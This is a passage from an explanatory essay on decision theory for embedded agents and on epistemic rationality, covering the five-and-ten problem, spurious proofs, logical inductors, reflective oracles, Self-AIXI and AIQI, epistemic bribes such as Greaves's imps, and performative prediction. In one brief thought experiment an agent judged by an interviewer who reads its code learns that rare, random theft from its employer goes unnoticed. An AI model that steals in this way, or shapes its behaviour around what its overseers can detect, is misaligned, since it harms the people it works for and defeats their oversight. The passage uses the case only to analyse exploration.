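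A pessimist can keep its credences calibrated if it applies caution only to its choices. If it applies caution to its credences too, it replaces one bias with another, like the engineer who raised her credence in a fault "to be on the safe side".

Another way to correct the overestimate is to measure the winner again. The errors in a new, independent estimate did not affect the selection, so in the ten-option example the new estimate averages the true 1.09. In *Winner’s Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) warn against relying on models instead, as when analysts fit a model to data, use it to choose a policy and then use a model again to estimate how much good the policy will do. Using a case study of matching refugees to places to live, they argue that such estimates overstate the policies’ benefits.

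New measurements can also improve the choice itself, which shrinkage can't do when all the estimates are equally reliable. If the agent measures all ten options a second time and averages the results, the option it picks is worth 1.26 on average instead of 1.09. With perfect information, the average would be 1.54. The second round therefore adds about 0.17, and a maximiser will skip it if taking the measurements would lose more value than that.

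## Agents that must predict their own choices

An agent that compares options by their estimated value usually treats its own choice as an input to the world rather than part of it. AIXI, for example, sends actions to an environment and receives observations back, but it isn't inside any of the environments it considers. An *embedded agent* is part of the world it reasons about, so a complete set of beliefs about that world includes a belief about what the agent is about to do. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare an agent outside its environment to someone playing a video game, who can consider what each button press would lead to. An embedded agent will take only one of its options, and if it already knows which, it is hard to say what it should believe would happen if it took the others.

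### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It is already certain that it will take the $5. To compare the two acts by their expected payoffs, it needs its credence that it will get $10 given that it takes the $10 bill. By the standard definition, this is

P(takes $10 and gets $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0,

which is undefined. The agent therefore has nothing to compare with the $5.

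A tiny credence in taking the $10 makes the ratio defined, but its value may still be unreasonable. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.999 that it will take the $5 bill and get $5, and a credence of 0.001 that it will take the $10 bill and get nothing. These credences obey the laws of probability. They give taking the $5 bill an expected payoff of $5 and taking the $10 bill an expected payoff of $0, so the agent takes the $5 bill. Its prediction of its own act then has a Brier score of 0.000001.

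Another agent might have a credence of 0.999 that it will take the $10 bill and get $10, and 0.001 that it will take the $5 bill and get $5. It predicts itself just as well as the first agent and earns twice as much. Each agent's beliefs lead to the choice that confirms them, so we can't tell from accurate self-prediction which agent is choosing well.

### A proof that makes itself true

The agent can make the wrong choice even if it knows exactly how the world works. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and the world's program, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.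 If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

In standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent eventually finds it and, since 5 is greater than 0, takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the world pays $5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10.
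3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this too, since it follows from the two programs.
4. Löb's theorem (1955) states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
5. P is therefore provable, so the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. P is true as a logical conditional but false as a claim about what would have happened if the agent had taken the $10. The agent's mistake is to use the logical conditional to judge the consequences of its choices, though it makes no logical error and has no false beliefs about its act or its payoff. More thought doesn't help, because the agent finds the spurious proof by searching longer.

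One could redesign the agent to act on the first proof it finds about the payoffs of both acts. In this simple world the correct proof is very short, so the agent would take the $10. But if the world's program is harder to predict, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, and the agent may find the spurious one first.

A better defence is for the agent to defy such proofs. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that if an agent always goes along with proofs about its own acts, such a proof can commit it to any act, whether an adversary supplies the proof or the agent thinks of it. The agent should instead be willing to do something else if it finds a proof that it will take a particular act. Finding such a proof would then make its conclusion false, so if the proof system is sound, the agent will never find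 one.

People take the $10 without difficulty, even though they know in advance that they will. Someone who imagines taking the $5 might think "I'd have to be blind", but still sees that they would end up with less money. Demski and Garrabrant think the problem matters because nobody has a good formal account of what people are doing when they get it right, not because they expect future machines to be stuck taking $5 bills.

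### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its choice

Some philosophers would reject the problem's first assumption, that an agent can be certain of taking the $5 while still deciding. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that an agent should not have credences about the options she is choosing between, and Wolfgang Spohn has defended a similar view since 1977.

Levi's main argument uses a bet. Suppose someone prefers the $10 to the $5, and you offer her a bet that pays $1 if she takes the $10. She can guarantee a win by taking the $10, which she already wants to do, so she should pay anything up to $1 for the bet. If her credence equals the rate at which she would bet, she must be certain that she will take the $10. But then taking the $5 is no longer a real possibility for her, and with only one option left, a theory of rational choice cannot guide her. Levi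 concludes that while she is deciding, she should have no credence about which option she will take.

Bets on the option she likes less don't measure her beliefs any better. She should refuse to pay $1 for a bet that returns $5 if she takes the $5 bill, because she would end up with $9 instead of $10. But she should pay $10 for a bet with much worse odds, which returns $20 if she takes the $5 bill, because she would end up with $15. Her willingness to bet depends on how much she can gain by changing her choice, not on how likely she thinks she is to take the $5 bill.

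Spohn argues that an agent's credences about which option she will choose are useless for deliberation, and Levi agrees. The value of taking the $10 depends on what would follow from taking it, not on how likely the agent is to take it. Levi claims only that an agent can't use such credences to work out the expected value of her options, not that they are always incoherent.

In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the view that you can't have credences about your own choice while you are deliberating. In one of his examples, you are choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and you know that your wife will be worried if and only if you go to Iraq. If you can't have a credence about where you will go, you can't have one about whether she will be worried either. Hájek also finds it odd that your friends could have a credence about your choice when you couldn't,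 since you know more about your own intentions than they do. And if you had a credence yesterday, it would have to vanish when you began deliberating and reappear when you finished, and neither change would follow the rule of conditionalisation.

James Joyce also thinks agents can have beliefs about their own acts while deliberating, and that they need these beliefs to see themselves as free to act. On his account, an intention is a kind of belief that helps make itself true, and the agent revises it as she deliberates. But he agrees with Levi that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should".

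In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) trace the dispute to a feature of first-person thought called *transparency*. If somebody asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not your own psychology. Similarly, if you are still deciding whether to take the $10 and somebody asks whether you will, you think about whether to take it. You can learn what you will do by deciding, but until then you can't also forecast your choice from evidence about yourself.

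Liu and Price think the gaps Hájek objects to are harmless. A detective might be 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, learn something important over lunch, and spend the afternoon working out what it means. Until she finishes, reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, but she has no new credence to report. They also think much of the disagreement is about words. An agent could keep a record of her earlier credence, or carry a phone that predicts her choices, and people can count the record or the prediction as her credence if they like.

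This diagnosis is plausible for people, but it doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. A program that can read its own code may be able to work out what it will do, and that information can affect its calculations whatever we call it. Joyce and Levi agree that the likelihood of an act is no reason to do it. The agent that takes the $5 breaks this rule indirectly, because its certainty about its act distorts its estimate of the alternative. Levi's thesis is also limited to the options an agent is choosing between now. Anyone who makes long-term plans has to predict their own later choices, as Odysseus did before he sailed past the sirens. Formal work on embedded agents has therefore mostly tried to make self-prediction safe rather than avoid it.

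### Giving every act a chance

The simplest repair is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent occasionally picks an act at random. Suppose it faces the five-and-ten problem every day and chooses by coin toss on 2% of days, so that each bill has at least a 1% chance of being chosen. Even if it otherwise takes the $5, it will take the $10 about ten times in a thousand days and get $10 each time. Once this evidence has corrected its estimate, it takes the $10 whenever it isn't exploring. It still takes the $5 on 1% of days, so it averages 5 cents a day less than the optimum.

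Exploration only works if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat exploratory days as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which the agent does something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do. The agent also has to face similar decisions many times, so exploration can't help with a choice it makes only once.

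The agent needs more than uncertainty about its act. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent always takes the left path because it thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case other things would probably go badly too. This belief may be accurate, since only damage makes it turn right. Deliberate exploration breaks the link between turning right and damage, because most of the agent's right turns then happen when its circuits are fine.

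However, an action taken at random may have different results from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. Suppose the job is worth 100 and stealing from the employer is worth another 50. The interviewer might overlook a rare, random theft, so the agent's experience would suggest that stealing is worth 150 in total. But if the agent learned from this to steal regularly, the interviewer would see that in its code and reject it, leaving it with 0. The agent was right about the results of stealing at random, but it needed to know the results of stealing as a policy.

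Exploration can also be dangerous. An agent that keeps trying everything will eventually try something fatal if it can, as Cohen and colleagues showed for asymptotically optimal agents.

### Logical inductors

An agent with limited computing power can know its own program without yet having worked out what it will do. It then needs credences about logical facts as well as about the outside world. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a way to assign them, called *logical induction*. A logical inductor's credence in a mathematical or logical sentence is the price it sets for a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. It revises these prices every day so that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

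These prices tend to be calibrated. If the inductor kept pricing shares at 0.7 when only 60% of them paid out, a trader could keep selling them at a profit. Garrabrant and colleagues studied sequences of sentences that a fast program can list and that are all eventually proved or refuted. They proved that if the average gap between price and truth converges for such a sequence, it converges to zero. Logical inductors can also handle self-refuting predictions. Suppose an agent takes the $10 exactly when its credence that it will do so is below 0.5. Any credence below 0.5 is too low because the agent takes the money, and any higher credence is too high because it doesn't. Over a series of such sentences, a logical inductor's prices approach 0.5.

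The proofs don't assume that the inductor's initial hypotheses include the truth. A computer could run the procedure in principle, though far too slowly to be useful.

But these results concern only beliefs. Suppose an agent uses a logical inductor's prices to estimate the expected payoff of each act, then takes the act with the highest estimate. On any day when it takes the $5, all bets about what would follow from taking the $10 are in effect called off. A trader that bets that taking the $10 would pay nothing therefore never loses much money, as long as the agent's prices reflect that bet. The agent could take the $5 every day even with perfectly calibrated prices. To settle these bets it would need to explore, which has the same problems described earlier.

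### Reflective oracles

A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2015. You can ask the oracle whether the probability that a program produces a certain output is above some threshold. It answers correctly unless the probability equals the threshold, in which case it may answer at random.

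The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose an agent asks whether it will take the $10 with a probability above 0.5, and then takes it only if the answer is "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", the agent would never take the $10, and if it always answered "no", the agent always would. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the agent takes the $10 with a probability of exactly 0.5, the only probability at which the oracle may answer at random.

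Researchers mainly use reflective oracles to solve the *grain of truth* problem. Bayesian agents reliably learn to predict the world only if their prior gives positive weight to a correct description of it. Otherwise, as Demski and Garrabrant note, their credences may never settle and may not be calibrated. This requirement is awkward for an embedded agent because a correct description of its world includes its own behaviour, which depends on its prior. With a reflective oracle, researchers can define a set of hypotheses broad enough to include the agents that reason with that set.

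A reflective oracle thus lets an agent predict itself and others consistently. It doesn't by itself determine what would happen if the agent took an action it is certain it won't take, so nothing about optimal choice follows without a further rule for choosing. No ordinary computer could do everything a reflective oracle does.

### Agents that learn to predict themselves

AIXI plans by considering every possible sequence of future acts. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an alternative, Self-AIXI, which has credences about its own behaviour as well as its environment. At each step, it estimates how well each act would turn out if it then behaved as it predicts, and takes the act with the highest estimate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing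 what strategy we will follow.

A false belief about itself can keep an agent that must predict its own choices from starting a worthwhile project. Suppose a project has two steps. The first loses 1 and the second earns 3. If the agent has a credence of only 0.2 that it would finish, it values starting at 0.2 × 3 − 1 = −0.4, so it never starts. If it did start, it would finish, because by then finishing would be worth 3 and stopping would be worth 0. The agent correctly predicts that it won't start, so it never finds out that it would have finished.

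According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), the 2023 work shows that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI under suitable assumptions, but the agent still has to explore enough. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) regard some of those assumptions as unjustified and credit Cole Wyeth with noticing this. They add epsilon-exploration to Self-AIXI and prove that the agent eventually comes within a small margin ε of the best value achievable from its current position. The proof covers every environment in a given class, but it requires the agent's prior to have a grain of truth about both the environment and its own policy. The margin can't shrink to zero because the agent never stops exploring.

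The proof relies on exploration to connect what the agent does with what it could have done. Given a grain of truth, the agent's predictions about what will actually happen converge to the truth. If every act always has at least a 1% chance of being chosen, an agent that is badly wrong about any act must also be at least slightly wrong about what will actually happen. As its predictions improve, its estimates for every act must therefore improve. Kim and Lee then show that an agent that keeps choosing the best next act according to nearly correct estimates ends up following a nearly optimal long-term policy.

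Longer plans make this link much weaker. If each act has a 1% chance of being taken, the agent's prediction error for a single act can be up to 200 times its error in predicting what will actually happen. For a sequence of three acts, it can be up to two million times as large. Suppose there are two possible acts, the discount factor is 0.9 and the best possible value is 1. To guarantee a margin of 0.1 for AIQI, another agent in the same paper, the proof limits exploration to at most one step in a thousand, and the guarantee applies only once the agent's prediction error is below about 10⁻¹²⁹. Such an agent might do well much sooner, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

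AIQI predicts only how much reward will follow each act, given how it tends to behave, and doesn't model its environment. Kim and Lee prove the same kind of guarantee for it. However, AIQI can go wrong if it learns from someone else's behaviour. If it studied people who always abandoned the two-step project, it would correctly learn that starting the project lost them 1, and it might never start, even though it would have finished. AIXI doesn't have this weakness, because it would learn to act optimally from such a record if any agent could.

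*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats the agent as part of the universe it predicts. Its agents have credences over whole universes and predict their own actions as well as their observations. If they give the true universe some positive credence (a "grain of truth"), their predictions converge to the truth even if other agents keep learning. The researchers use reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition and consider every computable universe.

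Agents that predict their own choices can treat those choices as evidence about what other agents will choose. Suppose two exact copies play one round of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but one that defects while the other cooperates gets 4. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice as it does will compare 3 with 1 and cooperate, as evidential decision theory recommends. A causal decision theorist might be just as certain that the copy will match her choice, but she would defect, because her choice can't affect the copy's and defecting earns her more whatever the copy does.

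The two approaches therefore give different guarantees about how well agents choose. Kim and Lee show that interacting AIQI agents that each meet the theorem's conditions approach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about itself. This allows copies to cooperate, but the guarantee is weaker in another respect, since an agent that always takes the $5 because it believes the $10 bill would pay nothing also meets it.

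## Thought experiments that reward inaccurate belief

In the five-and-ten problem, an unreasonable belief about the $10 bill costs the agent $5. But a false belief can also benefit an agent, if somebody rewards it or if holding it changes the world. Philosophers have invented cases of both kinds to test whether a rational agent could have reason to believe something against the evidence. The reward is money in the simplest cases and accuracy in the most puzzling ones.

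### A pill for certainty

The backer in the earlier example will fund the engineer only if she is sincerely certain that the device is sound. Her credence in a fault is 0.3, so she doesn't qualify, and she can't decide to be certain, because his money isn't evidence about the device. But suppose she could take a pill that would make her certain.

She can evaluate taking the pill as she would any other act. If the funding is worth 60, she expects 60 + 10 = 70 with the pill and 10 without it, because she will launch either way. Using her well-founded credence of 0.3, she can therefore conclude that she should take it. If the device came from the older line, with a fault probability of 0.6, she would cancel without the pill but launch with it. The launch would have an expected loss of 80, which is more than the 60 she would gain in funding. She should then refuse the pill, but an engineer who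 wrongly put the probability at 0.3 would take it.

The pill also prevents her from learning. Suppose she could use the free test that is wrong 10% of the time. Without the pill, she would launch only after a "sound" result, a policy worth 57. With the pill, her credence in a fault is 0, and conditionalising can never raise a credence of 0, so she would launch whatever the result. The pill is then worth taking only if the funding is worth more than 47.

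A strong maximiser could try to secure both benefits by connecting the test to the launch controls before taking the pill, so that the device launches only after a "sound" result. She would then expect 57 + 60 = 117. But once she is certain that the device is sound, she will think any alarm from the test would be false. By her new credences, leaving the controls connected is worth 90, and disconnecting them and launching is worth 100. She therefore has to make the connection irreversible.

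So the engineer's earlier and later selves disagree about what to do, although each maximises expected utility by her own credences. Only the later self believes against the evidence. Konek and Levinstein (2017) give a more ordinary example in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. Your evidence might make it epistemically rational to believe your partner is cheating on you, while it is practically rational to make yourself believe he isn't, if you can.

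### Whether evidence gives everyone a reason to believe

If epistemic rationality were a way of serving one's goals, the backer's money might seem to make the engineer's certainty rational in every sense. The philosopher W. V. Quine described the study of how we ought to believe as a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking". *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (Brössel, Eder and Huber, 2013) recounts Thomas Kelly's 2003 argument against this kind of view.

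Kelly's main objection is that what you have reason to believe doesn't seem to depend on what you want. You have no interest in knowing some truths and would rather not know others, such as the ending of a film you plan to see. If you get strong evidence for one of them anyway, you have reason to believe it, even though believing it serves none of your goals.

Adam Leite replied in 2007 that strong evidence for a claim doesn't by itself give you a reason to believe it. It would be pointless to form any opinion about many claims, and you aren't irrational for ignoring them. Kelly answered that if this were right, it shouldn't sound odd to say "I have overwhelming evidence that this is true, but no reason to think that it is," though it does.

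Brössel and colleagues defend a position between the two. They agree with Kelly that it is epistemically rational to believe what your evidence supports, but they hold that evidence gives you a reason to believe a claim only if you want the truth about it. They compare this to buying a lottery ticket. If the ticket would increase your expected wealth, there is a financial reason to buy it, but that is a reason for you to buy it only if you care about wealth.

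On this account, Kelly's sentence sounds odd because people usually want the truth, so we assume this goal unless told otherwise. A grieving mother, though, might want comfort rather than the truth, and so want to believe that her dead son was a good person. If the belief does comfort her, she has a reason to hold it given her goals, but that doesn't make it epistemically rational.

The engineer's case has the same structure. If she has the goal of believing the truth about the device, she has reason to keep her credence at 0.3, but her actual goals may give her reason to be certain. Kelly could agree that the engineer has reason to stay at 0.3, and would deny only that this reason depends on her having that goal. The two sides therefore disagree about why beliefs should follow the evidence, but they agree that no payment changes what the evidence supports.

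An agent can't choose all of its credences for their usefulness, because a calculation of expected utility has to start from credences that weren't chosen that way. The engineer used her credence of 0.3 to work out what the pill was worth. If she had adopted that credence because it was useful, she would have needed an earlier credence to work out that it was. Evidence is the obvious source of these starting credences.

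### The garden of imps

Brössel and colleagues first consider the goal of believing the truth about one claim at a time. An agent that wants all of its credences to be accurate might have reason to make one of them less accurate so that the rest are more accurate. Hilary Greaves described such a case in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013).

Emily is walking in a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is y, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − y/2. Emily cares only about the accuracy of her credences.

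If she believes what she sees, y is 1, so each of the other ten children has an even chance of coming out. Her best option is then a credence of 0.5 that each will come out, which scores 0.25 whether or not that child does. If she can persuade herself that there is no child in front of her, y is 0 and all ten are certain to come out, so she can be certain that they will.

| | Squared error about the visible child | Squared error about each of the ten others | Total | Average over eleven |
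|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily believes her eyes | 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 10/44, or about 0.23 |
| Emily denies that the child is there | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/11, or about 0.09 |

Denying what she can plainly see cuts her average Brier score by more than half. Konek and Levinstein also work out the total for credences in between. She expects a squared error of (1 − y)² about the visible child and (y/2)(1 − y/2) about each of the others, so her expected total is

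(1 − y)² + 10 × (y/2)(1 − y/2) = 1 + 3y − 1.5y².

This total rises steadily from 1 at y = 0 to 2.5 at y = 1, so even a small drop in her credence improves her score a little. With n children in the summerhouse, the total is 1 at y = 0 and n/4 at y = 1, so denying that the visible child is there gives the better score whenever n is more than four.

Using a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score doesn't prevent this, because Emily's credences affect the outcome. Most people would still say she ought to believe what she sees, and Greaves agrees that this is our intuitive notion of rationality. If that notion is right, either rational belief isn't simply a matter of maximising accuracy, or the calculation is flawed.

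### Counting the other falsehoods

In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) think the calculation leaves out nearly everything Emily is wrong about. One example is the claim that the first summerhouse child comes out if and only if there is a child in front of her. If she believes her eyes, her credence in this claim is 0.5. If she takes the bribe, her credence falls to 0, although the claim is now certain to be true. Taking the bribe makes her more accurate about some other compound claims. For instance, her credence that the first two summerhouse children both come out rises from 0.25 to 1, and both do come out.

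There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible combinations of who is playing and who isn't. Each claim about the children corresponds to the set of combinations in which it is true, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ distinct claims. If Emily takes the bribe, she is certain that the ten summerhouse children are playing and the one in front of her isn't there, when in fact all eleven are playing. She is completely wrong about any claim that is true in only one of these two combinations, and exactly right about every other claim. Half of all claims are true in only one of the two, so her average Brier score across all claims is 0.5.

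If she believes her eyes, she spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 combinations that include the visible child. Her average score is then just under 0.25, about half as bad as with the bribe. Adding more summerhouse children doesn't change this, because her average stays at 0.5 if she takes the bribe and never exceeds 0.25 if she doesn't. Joyce and Weatherson prove that 0.5 is the worst average that credences obeying the laws of probability can have, and that taking the bribe also scores worse under other proper scoring rules if they meet three mild conditions.

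Their reason for including compound claims applies even in cases without mind-reading children. Suppose one forecaster is sure that a single storm will arrive this week, and gives it a 75% chance of coming on Wednesday and a 25% chance of coming on Thursday. Another is sure there will be no storm. The storm comes on Thursday. Scored day by day, the first forecaster has a total squared error of 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 and the second has 1, even though the first was right that there would be a storm. If you score them on three possibilities (a storm on Wednesday, a storm on Thursday and no storm), the first still has 1.125, but the second has 2.

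This is a good reason to count some compound claims, but less clearly a reason to count them all equally. Most of the 2²⁰⁴⁸ claims are long, arbitrary combinations that nobody would consider. An agent that cared mainly about the eleven simple questions would still improve its score by taking the bribe. Joyce and Weatherson allow that this might make practical sense, but deny that it could ever be epistemically justified.

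Their result also applies only to bribes that require Emily to be certain of something completely false. Suppose she lowers her credence in the visible child to 0.4 instead of 0, so that each of the others has probability 0.8. Even when every compound claim counts equally, her expected average score is about 0.2485, compared with 0.2498 if she believes what she sees. An agent that cared only about accuracy would accept this bribe, even though the gain is tiny.

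Other bribes offer much more for a smaller distortion. In an example from Joyce and Weatherson, someone knows that one claim has a 90% chance of being true and another has a 50% chance. If she raises her credence in the first from 0.9 to 0.91, the second will become certain to be true, and she can then raise her credence in it to 1. Her expected average Brier score over the two claims improves from 0.17 to about 0.045. Joyce and Weatherson admit they have no full answer to this case, though they find it less obvious that taking the bribe would be irrational.

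Selim Berker would rule out all of these trades. He holds that whether a belief is epistemically good never depends on whether it leads to true or false beliefs about other things. Joyce and Weatherson think this rules out too much. Correcting incoherent credences, such as 0.3 that a device is faulty and 0.8 that it is sound, improves their total accuracy but makes one of them less accurate. If a gain in accuracy about one claim could never offset a loss about another, the engineer would have no accuracy-based reason to correct hers. In this case, though, she makes her credences fit the device better without changing the device.

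### Fitting the world or changing it

Konek and Levinstein base their reply to Greaves on that difference. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If he buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes butter when he bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. Actions are good when they make the world match what we want, and beliefs are good when they match the world.

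An agent can therefore ask how accurate she would become if she adopted a set of credences, counting everything that adopting them would cause, or she can ask how well those credences fit the world as it is. Suppose Emily has taken the bribe, but still has her visual evidence and knows how the children behave. She should recognise that being certain of all eleven children would fit the world better than her own credences do. If she adopted those credences, each of the ten would have only an even chance of coming out, and she would become less accurate than she is now. Konek and Levinstein still call her irrational, because on their account your credences are epistemically irrational if you think, or your evidence requires you to think, that some other credences would fit the world better.

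They apply the same test to two other cases from Greaves. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence, so the chance that he promotes her is 1 minus her credence that he will.

| | Credence that produces the most expected accuracy | Credences that are epistemically rational for Konek and Levinstein |
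|---|---|---|
| Emily, about the visible child | 0 | 1 |
| Bob, about the jump | 0 or 1 | any |
| Alice, about her promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Bob can guarantee a perfect score by being certain, either that he will succeed or that he will fail. But whatever credence he has will equal his actual chance, so he will have no reason to think any other credence fits better. Alice's credence matches her chance only at 0.5. (When forecasters publish predictions, they can face similar problems, because other people may react to what they say.)

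In a harsher version of Alice's case, her boss will certainly promote her if her credence is below 0.5 and certainly won't otherwise. No credence can then pass the test, because each would give her conclusive evidence for a different one. Konek and Levinstein accept that she is bound to be irrational. They point out that a machine that reads people's preferences could create the same problem for a practical choice, by always putting more money behind the button they like less.

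Their reply is most persuasive where they compare taking the bribe to other acts that affect how accurate our beliefs become, such as building a particle collider or reading your sister's diary. We don't call someone epistemically irrational for leaving the diary closed, even if reading it would have taught her a great deal. Getting oneself to deny a visible child has good and bad effects on accuracy, so whether to do it is also a practical question. Emily is then in the same position as the engineer with the pill, except that her reward is accuracy instead of money. If accuracy is all she wants, she maximises by taking the bribe, but the resulting belief is still irrational.

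### Carr's dilemma

This separation of acts from states has a drawback, which Carr describes in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*. Her main example resembles Bob's jump. A completely reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your credence that you will manage it. Before you learned this, your credence in success, conditional on the teacher's claim being true, was 0.5, so conditionalisation requires you to adopt a credence of 0.5. That guarantees you a Brier score of 0.25. But a credence of 1 would guarantee success and a credence of 0 would guarantee failure, so either would give you a perfect score of 0.

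Philosophers have argued that updating by conditionalisation always maximises expected accuracy. Carr points out that their calculation ignores any effect your credence has on the outcome. If your prior credence in success is 0.5, the calculation gives a credence of 0.5 an expected inaccuracy of 0.25 and a credence of 1 an expected inaccuracy of 0.5. Yet you know that if you had a credence of 1, your inaccuracy would be 0. The calculation therefore can't be measuring how accurate you should expect your credences to be if you adopt them.

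So we must choose between two ways of judging credences. If we count their effects, we can say that rational belief aims at accuracy, but we have to give up conditionalisation in cases like the handstand, and perhaps even the laws of probability. Suppose you will manage the handstand if and only if your credence in success is at most 0.5. The most accurate credences that obey those laws are 0.5 in success and 0.5 in failure, with a total squared error of 0.5. If you lower only your credence in failure, to 0, you will still succeed, and the total will be only 0.25. Michael Caie concluded in 2013 that such incoherent credences can be rational.

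If we ignore the effects of holding a belief, we keep the familiar rules, but we can no longer justify them by saying they bring us as close to the truth as possible. This also affects the standard accuracy argument against incoherent credences, which compares credences even in situations where nobody holds them.

Carr prefers to keep the rules. She gives three reasons why a middling credence that you will do the handstand can be rational. You might have good evidence, perhaps from past experience or a brain scan, that you tend to stay uncertain in such situations. What the teacher told you also gives you no more reason to expect success than failure. And it would be strange if the same evidence supported certainty that you will succeed and certainty that you will fail, but nothing in between. She concludes that following the evidence and aiming at accuracy are different goals, and that the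 rules need a new justification.

James Joyce has suggested a way to keep both. A causal decision theorist who expects to face Newcomb's problem should take a pill that will make her choose only the opaque box, if she can take it before the predictor acts. Causal decision theorists will still say she chose irrationally when she later takes only that box. We might similarly recommend acquiring incoherent credences while criticising the person who has them. Carr replies that this doesn't work for the original handstand. A credence of 1 is not itself at fault there, since it obeys the laws of probability and is certain to be accurate. The only fault is that you reached it by a bad method of updating, which is the method the aim of accuracy recommends.

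Konek and Levinstein respond that the familiar rules are a good means to accuracy, provided that an agent gets it by fitting its credences to the world. They compare two ways of giving a partner something she wants. You could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks, or you could find out what she already wants. The pill is more reliable, but only the second method is a way of choosing a good present.

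This makes sense of the calculation that ignores beliefs' effects, by treating it as a measure of fit. It doesn't fully answer Carr, because an agent that judges its credences by fit will sometimes knowingly pass up accuracy. Someone who wants only accuracy would still need a reason to care how it comes about. Without one, an agent that maximises accuracy will behave differently from an agent that always follows its evidence whenever beliefs have effects of this kind.

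### Pressing a button

So far we have assumed that Emily can choose her credences at will. Joyce and Weatherson doubt that anyone could in practice accept a bribe for belief, and think it may not even be conceptually possible. Carr says that such cases don't need to assume that people choose their beliefs, because we can judge a set of credences from the outside even if nobody decided to have them. But if people can't believe at will, an agent that wants the reward needs some other way to change its beliefs, such as the engineer's pill. *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, a 2022 post by Schwarz, therefore lets Emily change her credences by pressing a button.

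He compares Emily to a man in a case David Christensen published in 2000. The man, who has an amateur interest in fish, meets an expert at a party. He has a device that will find a question about fish on which they disagree and replace his belief with the expert's. Using the device seems reasonable, even though he would acquire beliefs for which he had seen no evidence. The difficulty is explaining why he may trade his beliefs for more accurate ones but Emily may not.

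The usual answer is that the device doesn't affect the fish, but Emily's belief affects the children. Schwarz thinks this difference is irrelevant. He thinks Emily's trade is bad because she would still have the experience of seeing a child while being certain that no child was there and that nothing was wrong with her eyes. The fish enthusiast would have no such mismatch between belief and experience.

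The mismatch disappears if the button also convinces Emily that she has taken a drug that makes her hallucinate children. Schwarz is less sure about this version, but still thinks she shouldn't press the button, since she has no evidence of having taken a drug. The fish enthusiast can defend his new beliefs by reasoning that they probably came from the expert, but if Emily remembers pressing the button, she will know that her belief about the drug came from a source that had nothing to do with whether it was true, so she couldn't reasonably keep it. The engineer would have the same trouble with her certainty if she remembered the pill.

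The button could erase that memory too, and the device could do the same to the fish enthusiast. It might even give him one false belief along with many true ones, and using it would still seem acceptable. Schwarz suggests that the cases still differ in how important the false belief is. A false belief about an angelfish does little harm, but we depend on our senses for nearly everything we learn. Even if Emily scores well on the ten children today, she may misjudge the next thing she sees if she thinks she is hallucinating.

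## Predictors whose predictions change the outcome

Emily's credence changes what happens only because the children in Greaves's garden can read her mind. A published forecast can have a similar effect because people react to it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives everyday examples: forecasts of inflation change what people buy, forecasts of crime change where the police patrol, and forecasts of mortality change who gets treatment. This is usually called *performative prediction*, a term Hudson traces to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts.

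When a prediction is performative, the Brier score no longer guarantees honest reports, and a forecaster may have to give up calibration to get the best possible score.

### Forecasting a bank run

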